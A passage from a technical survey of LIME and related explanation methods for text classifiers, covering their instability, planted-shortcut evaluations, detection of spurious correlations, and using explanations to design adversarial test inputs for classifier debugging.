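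Burger and colleagues' program, XAIFooler, searches for edits that change LIME's explanation. It replaces words with close substitutes and keeps the changes that most alter LIME's ranking of the words. The edits must preserve the prediction and the general meaning, leave the top-ranked words alone, and change at most a tenth of the text, or three words if the text is short. In a description of symptoms, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place to eleventh. Between 67% and 78% of the top words stayed in the list after XAIFooler's edits, compared with 76% to 93% when LIME was rerun on the same text with new random copies.

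These results come from a search for harmful edits, so a typical correction to a text should do less damage. LIME also doesn't cause every change in the explanation, because the classifier itself may respond differently to the new wording. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's problems and proposed remedies, notes that a person who sees an unstable explanation can't tell which part of the process caused it.

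### Checks before acting on an explanation

The easiest check is to run LIME or Anchors five or ten times with different random seeds and count how often each word appears. A word that appears every time with a similar weight deserves attention, while one that appears in half the runs may be there by chance. Fixing the seed makes the output identical each time only because it repeats the same sampling error. If the top words keep changing between seeds, the developer can double the number of altered copies of the text until the words stay the same.

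The developer should also report, next to the weights, how often the surrogate chooses the same class as the classifier and how closely it matches the classifier's probabilities. The first measure is not enough on its own. Another experiment in the eli5 tutorial changes at most three characters in each copy of the text. The surrogate then agrees with the classifier on more than 99.9% of copies, because nearly all of them stay in the same class, but its probabilities are still badly wrong, with a divergence of 0.71, compared with 0.02 for the tutorial's first explanation.

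A developer can next vary the settings that have no obviously correct value, by halving and doubling the kernel width and by comparing deleting words with replacing them with a placeholder. If "Posting" has a large positive weight under all of these settings, its importance does not depend on one kind of broken text. If its sign changes, the explanation supports no conclusion about the word. Finally, a counterfactual edit of the suspected word tests its importance on text that is still close to normal.

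### What the presence of words cannot express

LIME cannot reveal some faults, however many altered copies of the text it uses, because its surrogate model's only inputs are which words are present. The earlier classifier, which depended on whether the number of characters was odd or even, is an artificial example, but several realistic faults have the same form.

Suppose a classifier labels any article over 300 words as real news. When LIME deletes words, the article gets shorter, so every word gets some positive weight. Common words such as "the" get the most, because LIME removes all their occurrences together. A reader could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on function words. If LIME replaces words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, the length never changes and all the weights are zero.

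Word order causes a different problem. If one classifier detects "not" directly before "good" and another detects both words anywhere, their explanations can look the same for a review that contains "not good". Only a rearranged text, such as "good, not dull", would separate them. eli5 also warns about classifiers that depend on a word's position. If a classifier checks the third word, deleting the second moves another word into third place, so the second word appears to matter.

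The way LIME alters text can hide a classifier's reliance on word overlap between two sentences. Take an inference classifier that predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. It wrongly predicts that "The doctor saw the lawyer" entails "The lawyer saw the doctor". If a developer gives LIME both sentences as one text and uses the default setting, LIME removes each word from both sentences at once, so every word left in the hypothesis still occurs in the premise. The classifier therefore predicts entailment for every altered copy, and LIME gives every word a weight of zero.

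If LIME treats each occurrence separately, "lawyer" counts towards entailment in the premise and against it in the hypothesis. That correctly describes the rule, but few people would recognise the rule from it. The words also look relevant, so nothing would suggest a fault.

A classifier may also react to a missing word, for example by marking a job advertisement as fraudulent because it doesn't contain "salary". No altered copy contains "salary" either, so LIME can't give it a weight. The developer has to guess that the missing word matters and test this by adding it to the text. In all these cases, someone has to think of the feature before they can design alterations that change it.

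### Replacements written by a language model

Language models can fill the gaps in each altered copy so that it reads like a real sentence, though some models do this better than others. Anchors replaces words with "UNK" by default and can use BERT to choose replacements instead, but Lopardo and colleagues report that the resulting sentences are often still meaningless and that the process takes about ten times as long.

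*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to write the altered copies for a LIME-like explanation. According to Mihaila and colleagues, the model paraphrases freely, so one copy can change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once. If the prediction changes too, the surrogate cannot attribute the change to a particular word.

LIME-LLM restricts the language model more tightly. It first chooses masks, as LIME does. For each mask, the language model writes one text, filling the gaps and keeping the unmasked words exactly as they are. It writes 20 texts per explanation. In ten it must choose words that preserve the classifier's original prediction, and in the other ten it must choose words that push the prediction towards another class. LIME-LLM then fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to texts that resemble the original in both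 wording and meaning.

Fluent text creates a new difficulty, because the replacement is evidence too. Let *x* be the original text, *x*₋ the text without a certain word, *xᵣ* the text with a replacement for that word, and *p* the probability of the predicted class. Then

*p*(*x*) − *p*(*xᵣ*) = [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*₋)] + [*p*(*x*₋) − *p*(*xᵣ*)].

When a language model replaces a word, the change in the classifier's output combines the effect of losing the old word with the effect of gaining the new one. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was bad" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and 0.50 without "bad". If "brilliant" replaces "bad", the probability falls to 0.02, and more than half of that 0.93 drop comes from adding "brilliant". If "poor" replaces "bad", the probability falls only to 0.93, and "bad" seems not to matter. The result therefore depends on the language model's choice of replacement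 as well as on the classifier.

### Does LIME-LLM give better explanations?

Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on BERT classifiers with 150 texts: 50 positive and negative film reviews from SST-2, 50 hateful and offensive posts from HateXplain, and 50 ungrammatical sentences from CoLA. People had marked the words in each text that justified its label. The researchers calculated the ROC-AUC, the chance that a marked word gets a higher weight than an unmarked one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

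| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The paper reports that LIME-LLM improves on LIME by 34%, 87% and 135%. These percentages are large mainly because LIME's scores are low. On CoLA, LIME scores 0.255, which is far below chance, and LIME-LLM scores 0.598, only modestly above it. Reversing LIME's ranking would raise its score to 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, higher than LIME-LLM's on both.

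An explanation with no signal should score about 0.5, so LIME's score of 0.255 means that its explanations contained a signal and that the test scored it backwards. Mihaila and colleagues instead attribute LIME's failure to broken text, which they believe carries no useful signal for a task like CoLA.

The most likely reason is that the experiment used LIME's weights for the wrong class. By default, the LIME package explains class 1. In the usual numbering, that is "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain, and the test included no texts from either class. Words that made a sentence unacceptable would then have negative weights and rank last. In SST-2, class 1 is "positive", so the ranking would be right for the positive half of the texts and reversed for the negative half, and the score could average about 0.5. This conjecture would explain all three scores, but confirming it would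 require checking the experiment's code.

The kernel width is a second reason for doubt. The paper gives LIME's default as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. If the researchers set it to 0.75 in the text version, a copy of a 20-word sentence with one word missing would have a proximity weight of about 0.003, and nearly all the copies would have almost no effect on LIME's explanation. The comparison with LIME is therefore unreliable. The comparison with Integrated Gradients is more informative, and LIME-LLM leads it by 0.016 to 0.058. On a second measure, which puts more emphasis on finding the marked words without including others, Integrated Gradients is ahead on SST-2 and HateXplain.

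Even a fair comparison on this measure would reveal little about how useful the explanations are for debugging. Agreement with words that people marked measures whether an explanation is plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to the classifier. The researchers also deliberately kept only texts that the classifier got right. If the newsgroup classifier had been in the test, an explanation that highlighted "Posting" would have scored lower than one that highlighted "scripture", even though "Posting" exposes the classifier's fault.

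Some of the agreement is also built into the method. LIME-LLM tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and its language model is given the label each new text should suggest, so the explanation can reflect what the language model treats as important. LIME-LLM might rarely mask a header word that looks irrelevant, and a word that stays in every copy can't get a meaningful weight. Twenty copies are also very few, since a sentence with 25 distinct words has 25 weights to estimate.

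The choice of language model also matters. The score on SST-2 fell from 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was used for the main results, to 0.578 when GPT-4.1 wrote the altered texts, below that of Integrated Gradients. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the altered texts.

Fluent replacements are still useful for checking whether a classifier relies on a particular word. A developer can replace the word with several neutral alternatives, preferably from more than one source, and compare the results with those from deleting it. If the predicted probability falls by a similar amount each time, the drop is probably not caused by broken grammar or by any one replacement.

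## Do the methods find a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Explanation methods can contradict each other about a single word. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four methods to explain one prediction of a BERT sentiment classifier. "Eastwood" was the most important token according to one method and the least important according to two others, including LIME. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on the names of people in the films would not know which result to believe. To find out which methods to trust, Bastings and colleagues built classifiers with shortcuts they had chosen, so they knew what a faithful explanation had to show.

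### Planting a shortcut

In this kind of test, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, verify that the trained classifier relies on it, and then check whether the explanation ranks it first. A forerunner of this test, in the 2016 LIME paper, used ten artificial features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still calls the procedure important in 2026, because human annotations can't show what a model relies on.

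Bastings and colleagues used three English datasets with two classes each: short film-review sentences from SST-2, IMDB film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. They planted three kinds of shortcut, made of tokens that did not occur in the original data:

- **Single token.** A text containing "#0" has label 0, and a text containing "#1" has label 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
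- **Ordered pair.** Both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The researchers made each planted example by inserting the tokens at random positions in a random text and setting the label according to the rule. A positive review could therefore end up with a negative label. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a single token did not reliably predict the label.

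They then tested the classifiers on texts that all contained the shortcut. Classifiers trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while classifiers of the same design trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The planted tokens were therefore the only useful clue in these texts. On ordinary test texts, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so a normal held-out test would have shown almost no sign of them.

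### LIME against gradient methods

The main measure was precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that the explanation ranks at the top, which means the top two places for a two-token shortcut. The researchers tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one word at a time.

The comparison covers LIME and three methods that need access to the network's internals. The gradient method measures how much the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. Gradient × input multiplies that gradient by the numbers themselves. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from an uninformative baseline to the text. The table gives each method's precision, averaged over the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 altered copies with "UNK" in place of removed words, and Integrated Gradients used the baseline that worked best for each network.

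| Network | Planted shortcut | LIME | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Single token | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | Token in context | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| LSTM | Ordered pair | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BERT | Single token | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| BERT | Token in context | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| BERT | Ordered pair | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

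LIME found single-token shortcuts almost every time. It was also the most consistent method, since each of the others fell to 0.57 or lower in at least one row. But for BERT, the gradient method was clearly better on two-token shortcuts, and Bastings and colleagues recommend it for that network. A developer who can reach a classifier only through an API can't use the gradient method, and its scores have no sign, so they don't show which class a token supports.

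LIME's errors on two-token shortcuts could mislead a developer. With BERT on the long IMDB reviews, LIME's precision for the token-in-context shortcut was 0.77, but a reader would have had to go down 97 places in the list, on average, to find both tokens. LIME often ranked one token at the top and the other far down the list. A developer might then conclude that "#0" alone decides the label, insert it into a few texts, see no effect and wrongly dismiss the shortcut. Even with a perfect score on the ordered pair, LIME would not show the developer that the order matters.

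### Settings that failed

Small technical choices sometimes made more difference than the choice of method. The gradient method produces many numbers per word, which the results above combine into an overall size. When Bastings and colleagues averaged them instead, precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative numbers cancelled. Integrated Gradients with padding tokens as its baseline scored as low as 0.10 on BERT.

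LIME needed many altered copies of a text to identify the shortcut reliably. For the single-token shortcut in Wikipedia comments, its precision on BERT was 0.67 with 100 copies, 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. Making the copies by deleting words usually gave worse results than replacing the words with "UNK". With 3,000 copies, the average precision for ordered-pair shortcuts on BERT was 0.66 with deletion and 0.75 with "UNK".

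"UNK" also worked better than BERT's mask token in most cases, whereas Hase and colleagues found the mask token among the best replacements for preserving accuracy. Bastings and colleagues suspect they got their result because their classifiers had seen "UNK" but not the mask token during fine-tuning. If so, the best replacement depends on what the classifier has seen in training.

These are early results from a single training run of each classifier. The study did not test Anchors, so it does not show how often Anchors would return the planted tokens.

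### Actor names in GPT-2

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, repeated the test with a more natural shortcut and a different kind of transformer, GPT-2. They planted actors' names in two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews, so that one name (e.g. Morgan Freeman) appeared only in positive training reviews and another (e.g. Adam Sandler) only in negative ones. Planting each name in only 72 reviews, 0.3% of the training data, had a large effect. When a name contradicted the sentiment of a test review, accuracy was 33 points lower on average than with the original actor's name. With names in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified nearly all of these test reviews.

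To compare explanation methods, the researchers explained 1,000 positive reviews twice each, once with the "negative" actor's name and once with a random name. LIME ranked planted names above random ones about as well as their own method, which uses the network's internal attention, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. But LIME's scores for the two groups were closer together relative to their spread, so a developer who didn't know which names were planted would have found it harder to decide how large a weight should cause concern.

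Earlier research had found that sentiment classifiers use numerical ratings in reviews as shortcuts. Eshuijs and colleagues also examine a review containing "Rating: 4/10". Their method gave "10" by far the highest score, while LIME gave the rating little weight and ranked "vampire" first. They count this in favour of their method but, unlike with the actors' names, they had not verified that GPT-2 relied on the rating in this review. Deleting "4/10" and checking whether the prediction changed would have been a more direct test.

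GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the study extends the finding to another architecture more than to modern models.

### Confirming and discovering

All these tests resemble confirming a suspicion, because every test text contains the shortcut and the researchers know which tokens to look for. A developer who suspects that "never" is a shortcut can do much the same by choosing texts that contain it, generating explanations for the class it is supposed to favour and checking its weight, but one without a suspicion doesn't know which texts, class or words to examine. A high score in a planted-shortcut test is therefore necessary for discovery but far from sufficient.

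A single explanation is also not enough to support the conclusion that a developer wants to draw. *ExSum* (2022) points out that when people say a model relies on a shortcut, they mean that it does so in any input with that feature.

### Testing for unknown shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, but they used images rather than text. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner.

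They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a signal (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network "spurious" if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class associated with the signal, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

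The study covered four gradient-based methods, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defined in advance, and influence functions rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction. For the gradient-based methods, the researchers scored how similar the explanations looked, with 1 meaning identical. The results below are for the tag in hand X-rays.

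| Question | Explanations compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method show a known signal? | Spurious network on a tagged image, and an ideal explanation that highlights only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Could it miss an unknown signal? | Spurious and normal networks, both on an untagged image | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| Could it raise a false alarm? | Normal and spurious networks, both on a tagged image | 0.51 to 0.68 |

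High similarity is good in the first row and bad in the other two. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient-based methods can show a visible signal if the user examines images that contain it, but that they don't reliably reveal an unknown one. The methods also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not use it. None reliably showed that the network used the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

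The second row is hard to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the spurious network's explanations did look different from the normal network's. But two normal networks would also produce somewhat different explanations, and an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

In the user study, researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who had not been warned about spurious signals gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 3 with each of the three explanation methods tested, and 4 when they saw only its predictions. The explanations made them a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who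 had been warned, only those using TCAV gave it a median rating below 3.

### The reply

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these similarity scores are a poor measure. They built ideal explanations, which highlighted exactly what each network used, and random ones made of pure noise. On their simple images, the ideal explanations scored 1.00 for showing a known signal and the random ones scored 0.97. On the other two measures, both scored about 0.99. Because the scores barely separate perfect explanations from noise, they don't support strong conclusions, although they might separate the two better on real X-rays.

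They proposed replacing the person with a second classifier, which takes an explanation and predicts whether the network behind it relies on a spurious signal. For each signal they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks, then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on the rest, where guessing would score 50%. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier scored between 72% and 83% on one set of simple shapes and at least 98% on another. On the second set it was nearly always right even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to a class unconnected to it, where a person could see nothing suspicious.

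The reply successfully challenges the similarity scores, but it doesn't show that a developer would discover an unknown fault. The second classifier learned from 70 networks with the same fault, each labelled as faulty, whereas a developer usually has one network and no labels. Explanations can contain traces of a shortcut, but Cardozo and colleagues themselves say that people often can't perceive them, which fits the result of the user study.

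### How far the image results apply to LIME on text

Neither study tested LIME or used text. The problem of the untagged image applies even more strictly to LIME, which gives no weight to words missing from the text. The blurred background has counterparts in text, such as length and writing style.

The false alarms probably apply much less to text. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found strong evidence of them in images. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with the same watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The watermark helped to predict the class only in the first condition, yet all five methods they tested highlighted it in every condition. Its presence in the test image explained at least 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area,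 while its usefulness in training explained at most 3%. The explanations resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all.

These methods work from the network's internal calculations, and a watermark has sharp edges. LIME uses only the classifier's output, so a word that the classifier ignores should get a small weight, however conspicuous it is. The test on GPT-2 supports this, since LIME usually gave random names less weight than planted ones. The experiment by Clark and colleagues would still be worth repeating on text, with a conspicuous word that appears equally often in both classes.

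The user study's result may also apply to text, but people don't always miss the shortcut. In the husky experiment from the 2016 LIME paper, nearly all the students mentioned the snow after seeing the explanations. But many shortcuts in text are less obvious than the snow, which was easy to see, covered the background and was irrelevant to telling a wolf from a dog.

### Why a person can miss the shortcut

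A developer can find a shortcut only if it appears in the explanations they happen to read. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, criticise evaluations that skip the search by showing people only texts with the fault. They created a natural-looking shortcut by removing every negative sentence containing "movie" from the SST training data. A BERT classifier trained on the rest scored 47.5% on test sentences containing "movie", slightly worse than guessing, but such sentences made up less than 3.3% of the data.

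If a share *s* of texts contains a shortcut, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen texts contains it is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

When *s* is 3.3%, a developer who reads ten explanations has a 28% chance of seeing such a text, and needs to read 90 to raise the chance to 95%. Even then, only about three of the 90 texts would contain the word, and LIME would have to rank it highly in those. Choosing texts with submodular pick, or grouping explanations by word, can improve the odds, but LIME must first explain many texts.

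To be found, the shortcut must also consist of words that look wrong. Invented tokens such as "#0" look wrong, and so do header words in a decision about religion. Idahl and colleagues point out that unnatural planted words make a test too easy, because people might notice them in the raw texts without any explanation. "Movie" is harder to recognize as a shortcut because it looks harmless in a film review, and a developer might take its positive weight for noise unless it turned up repeatedly.

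A shortcut is even harder to spot when it relies on words that are relevant to the task. Toxicity classifiers are known to rely too heavily on words for groups of people. In an abusive comment about a religious group, an explanation that highlights the group's name looks sensible because the group is the target of the abuse. The same highlighting would look wrong in a friendly comment that the classifier had flagged, but the developer has to come across such a comment first. Reading more explanations of correctly classified abuse would only strengthen the false impression that the classifier uses the name sensibly.

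These difficulties arise even when nobody is hiding anything. A model's owner can also manipulate such explanations to hide a shortcut, so they are weak evidence in an audit of an uncooperative owner.

### Searching the whole training set

A program can search every training text for suspicious phrases, so nobody has to come across the right explanation by chance. In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) describe a black-box method that does this, and they consider Anchors too slow to run on an entire training set. Like the pattern search in *UNMASK*, their method counts candidate phrases and also tests them on the classifier.

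DISCO first collects word sequences that occur often in the training data. It then measures how strongly each sequence *s* is associated with a predicted class *y*:

NPMI(*s*, *y*) = log[P(*y* | *s*) / P(*y*)] / −log P(*s*, *y*).

The result is 0 if the sequence and the class are unrelated and 1 if each occurs only with the other. Finally, the program places the sequence in neutral contexts, which the classifier scores close to 50%, and checks whether the sequence still leads to the same prediction. In the paper's example, "because he's" passes this check as a shortcut for negative sentiment, although the phrase expresses no opinion.

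The method found every shortcut the researchers had planted in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. However, its first two steps favour common sequences. Suppose a phrase occurs in 2% of texts, the classifier labels all of them negative, and half of all its predictions are negative. The formula gives this perfect association a score of only 0.18, so a strict threshold would discard the phrase.

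DISCO also does not separate legitimate cues from spurious ones. Its output can include both "the best movie" and "because he's", and a person has to decide which are spurious. That is easier with a list of phrases than with thousands of separate explanations, but the person could still mistake a group's name for a legitimate cue in a toxicity classifier.

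## How can an explanation guide the writing of adversarial test inputs?

A developer who finds "because he's" on a list of suspicious phrases, or "posting" at the top of a LIME explanation, has only a suspicion. Testing it requires adversarial test inputs, which are texts that someone writes or a program searches for to make the classifier fail even though a person can easily tell the correct label. An explanation narrows the search for these texts by suggesting which words to change and which to keep.

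A classifier can fail an adversarial test by changing its prediction when the correct label stays the same, or by keeping its prediction when the correct label changes. LIME's word weights help find the first kind of failure, and anchors help find the second.

### When the prediction changes but the label should not

Suppose a classifier sorts book reviews into positive and negative, and LIME gives "tablet" a large positive weight in "I read it on my tablet and loved every page." The device someone reads on has no bearing on whether they liked the book, so the developer can try three edits that should make no difference:

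- Delete the word: "I read it and loved every page."
- Replace it: "I read it on my sofa and loved every page."
- Insert it into a negative review: "I read it on my tablet. The plot made no sense."

Deleting or replacing "tablet" tests whether the prediction for this review depends on the word. It probably doesn't, because "loved" is enough for a positive prediction, so a developer who tried only these edits could wrongly conclude that "tablet" doesn't affect the classifier. These edits work better on misclassified reviews. If a negative review mentions a tablet and the classifier labels it positive, deleting the word may correct the prediction.

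Insertion is a harder test because the word has to outweigh real evidence for the other class. The LIME weight can be used to roughly estimate the effect. With a weight of 0.3, a negative review that scores 0.1 for positive would rise to about 0.4 and stay negative, while one that scores 0.3 would rise to about 0.6 and flip to positive. But the weight comes from a different review, so this estimate is only a guess until it is tested.

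### When the prediction stays but the label should change

To turn an anchor into a test, the developer keeps its words and rewrites the rest until the text deserves a different label.

For example, the words "not" and "bad" are the anchor for a positive prediction in "This film is not bad." The developer could write "This film is not funny, and the acting is bad", which contains both words but is negative. If the classifier still predicts positive, it is probably reacting to the two words wherever they occur instead of to the phrase "not bad". For comparison, the developer could test "This film is dull, and the acting is bad", which lacks "not". If the classifier calls that positive too, something other than the pair of words is causing the error.

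The classifier may fail fewer than 95% of these tests even if the anchor's precision is 0.95, because the program measured precision on altered copies that may contain little evidence for the other class, while the rewritten text contains plenty. "Superb" could be an anchor for a good classifier, which should still predict negative for "The superb cast can't save this tedious film." An anchor points to a fault only if the prediction stays the same after a rewrite that should have changed it. The image system that answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" failed in this way.

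A LIME weight near zero can suggest the same kind of test. If "not" gets almost no weight in "The food was not good", the developer can delete it and check whether the classifier's prediction changes to positive. These tests take more work than inserting a word, because someone has to relabel every rewritten text.

### A worked test with a control word

One flipped prediction proves little, since the review may have been close to the boundary anyway. To measure the effect of "tablet", the developer collects 200 negative reviews that the classifier labels correctly and that don't contain the word. Each review gets two altered versions, one starting with "I read it on my tablet." and the other with "I read it on my sofa." Suppose the prediction flips to positive in 120 reviews with "tablet" and 10 with "sofa", including 6 that flip with both. (The figures are invented.)

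| | Flips with "sofa" | Does not flip with "sofa" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with "tablet" | 6 | 114 | 120 |
| Does not flip with "tablet" | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

"Sofa" is the control word, used to measure how often adding any sentence flips a prediction, since a longer review may flip a few uncertain ones. "Tablet" flips the prediction for 60% of the reviews and "sofa" for 5%, a difference of 55 percentage points.

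The control word should resemble the suspect word in everything except the suspected link with a label. It should appear in the same place in the same sentence and be about as common in the training data, because a rare word may have little effect on the classifier's prediction. If "sofa" pushed predictions towards negative, the test would exaggerate the effect of "tablet", so two or three control words are safer than one.

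To calculate the uncertainty, give each review a score of 1 if only "tablet" flips it, −1 if only "sofa" does, and 0 otherwise. Let *n* be the number of reviews, *b* the number that only "tablet" flips and *c* the number that only "sofa" flips. Then

difference = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = (114 − 4)/200 = 0.55,

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √(118 − 60.5)/200 ≈ 0.038.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 48 to 62 points. With 50 reviews and the same proportions, it would be twice as wide.

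The 200 reviews have to be ones the developer hasn't already used to form the suspicion. The developer suspected "tablet" because its weights were large in the explanations they happened to read, and some of that may have been luck. Testing the word on the same reviews would count that luck again. A developer who tests 20 harmless words at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about one to look like a problem by chance, so testing many words calls for a stricter threshold or a second set of new texts.

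The result measures how strongly the word affects predictions, but not how many users the fault affects. If 2% of negative reviews mention a tablet and the word flips the prediction for 55% of those, the shortcut causes errors in about 1% of negative reviews.

### Checking the label

A flipped prediction is a failure only if the correct label stayed the same. Adding a neutral sentence rarely changes the correct label, but replacing words with synonyms often leaves it in doubt. Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning*, reproduce an example in which "offers that rare combination of entertainment and education" becomes "prescribes that sparse combination". The classifier switches from positive to negative, with 100% confidence in both predictions. They regard the meaning as unchanged, but "sparse" doesn't clearly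 express praise as "rare" does here.

The safest check is to ask people who know neither the intended label nor the classifier's prediction to label a mixture of original and altered texts. In *LimeAttack*, a paper on searching for adversarial inputs with LIME, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had two people judge each of 200 altered film reviews. Their answers matched the original label for 76.7% of the altered reviews and 81.2% of the unaltered ones, so the edits account for only a small part of the disagreement. Without the unaltered reviews for comparison, almost a quarter of the supposed failures would have seemed invalid.

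Suppose the people checking the "tablet" reviews find 12 whose label is no longer clear. The developer should drop both versions of each. Even if all 12 were among the 114 reviews that flipped only with "tablet", the difference would still be 98 out of 188, or 52 percentage points. A few labelling errors can't explain a difference this large, although they could easily produce one of 5 points.

### Rules, CheckList and Polyjuice

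Researchers have automated different parts of this work. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a program to find edits that preserve the meaning of a text but change the prediction. The program then generalises these edits into replacement rules that work on many texts. A rule might replace "is not" with "isn't".

In user studies, the program found good adversarial versions of more texts than people did, and its rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts had found. A rule is also more useful to a developer than a single failure, because it describes the fault and lets the developer count the texts it affects. But the program considers only edits that preserve meaning. It would miss the "tablet" shortcut, because a sentence about a tablet adds information to the original review.

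CheckList helps people plan tests and produce them in large numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) bases it on a grid that crosses language abilities, such as handling negation, with types of test. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the three types. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. An invariance test makes changes that should not affect the prediction, and a directional expectation test makes changes that should alter it in a particular way. Inserting "tablet" is an invariance test, and rewriting the text around "not" and "bad" is close to a directional one.

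A team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier found new bugs with CheckList, although they had already tested the classifier extensively. In another study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. These results support systematic testing in general rather than testing based on explanations. CheckList prompts developers to test abilities they might have forgotten, such as negation, but a list of abilities would not suggest the word "tablet". An explanation could supply the word, and CheckList's software could then generate the test texts.

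Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, writes the edited texts. It is a version of the language model GPT-2 further trained on existing pairs of original and edited texts, as Madsen and colleagues explain. The user can choose the type of edit. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types, including negation, insertion, deletion and changes of quantity.

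The user can also blank out the words that Polyjuice should replace, and an explanation could help choose them. A developer who suspects "tablet" could blank it out and get several fluent alternatives. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) did something similar with words that refer to sensitive characteristics. For each text, the researchers generated eight edits with those words blanked out and eight in which Polyjuice chose what to change, then kept the best of the 16. They had to remove leftover markers from some outputs.

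Polyjuice writes its edits without running the classifier. The developer then runs the classifier on them and can keep those that change its prediction most. Madsen and colleagues report that people could not predict how a classifier would behave on edits chosen this way. The Polyjuice paper takes this as a sign that the tool exposes potential weaknesses. *AutoCAD* (2022) notes that people still have to label the edits, because Polyjuice doesn't aim for a particular label. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that Polyjuice needs pairs of original and edited texts for training, which don't exist for every task. A current language model can write edits from an instruction alone, without such pairs.

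### Do word weights save queries?

A program that searches for failures has to query the classifier for every text it tries, so changing the most influential words first helps. LIME can rank the words, but deleting them one at a time is a simpler way to do it. LIME is worth using here if its ranking lets the program find failures with fewer queries.

Zhu and colleagues designed LimeAttack for APIs that return only the predicted class. Deleting one word rarely changes the class, so scoring words by deletion gives nearly all of them an importance of zero. LimeAttack instead masks random groups of words and fits a linear surrogate to the predicted classes. It uses only as many masked copies as the text has words, about 18 for a typical film review in the MR dataset. Weights from so few copies would be too unreliable to read as an explanation, but they may be good enough for deciding which words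 to try first.

The program skips common function words and tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each remaining word, starting with the highest-weighted words. After each round it keeps ten altered texts, some very similar to the original, some much less similar and some chosen at random. An attempt succeeds only if the program changes the predicted class by replacing less than 10% of the words.

With a limit of 100 queries per text, LimeAttack succeeded more often than four existing programs for the same setting in all 15 comparisons, but only by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Its lead over the best of the four was not statistically significant in seven of the 12 text classification comparisons. The four programs also search differently, starting from a heavily altered text and undoing changes, so these comparisons don't isolate the value of LIME's word ranking.

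A more direct experiment compared LIME's word order with a random order and kept the rest of LimeAttack the same. The classifier was BERT, and the limit was 1,000 queries.

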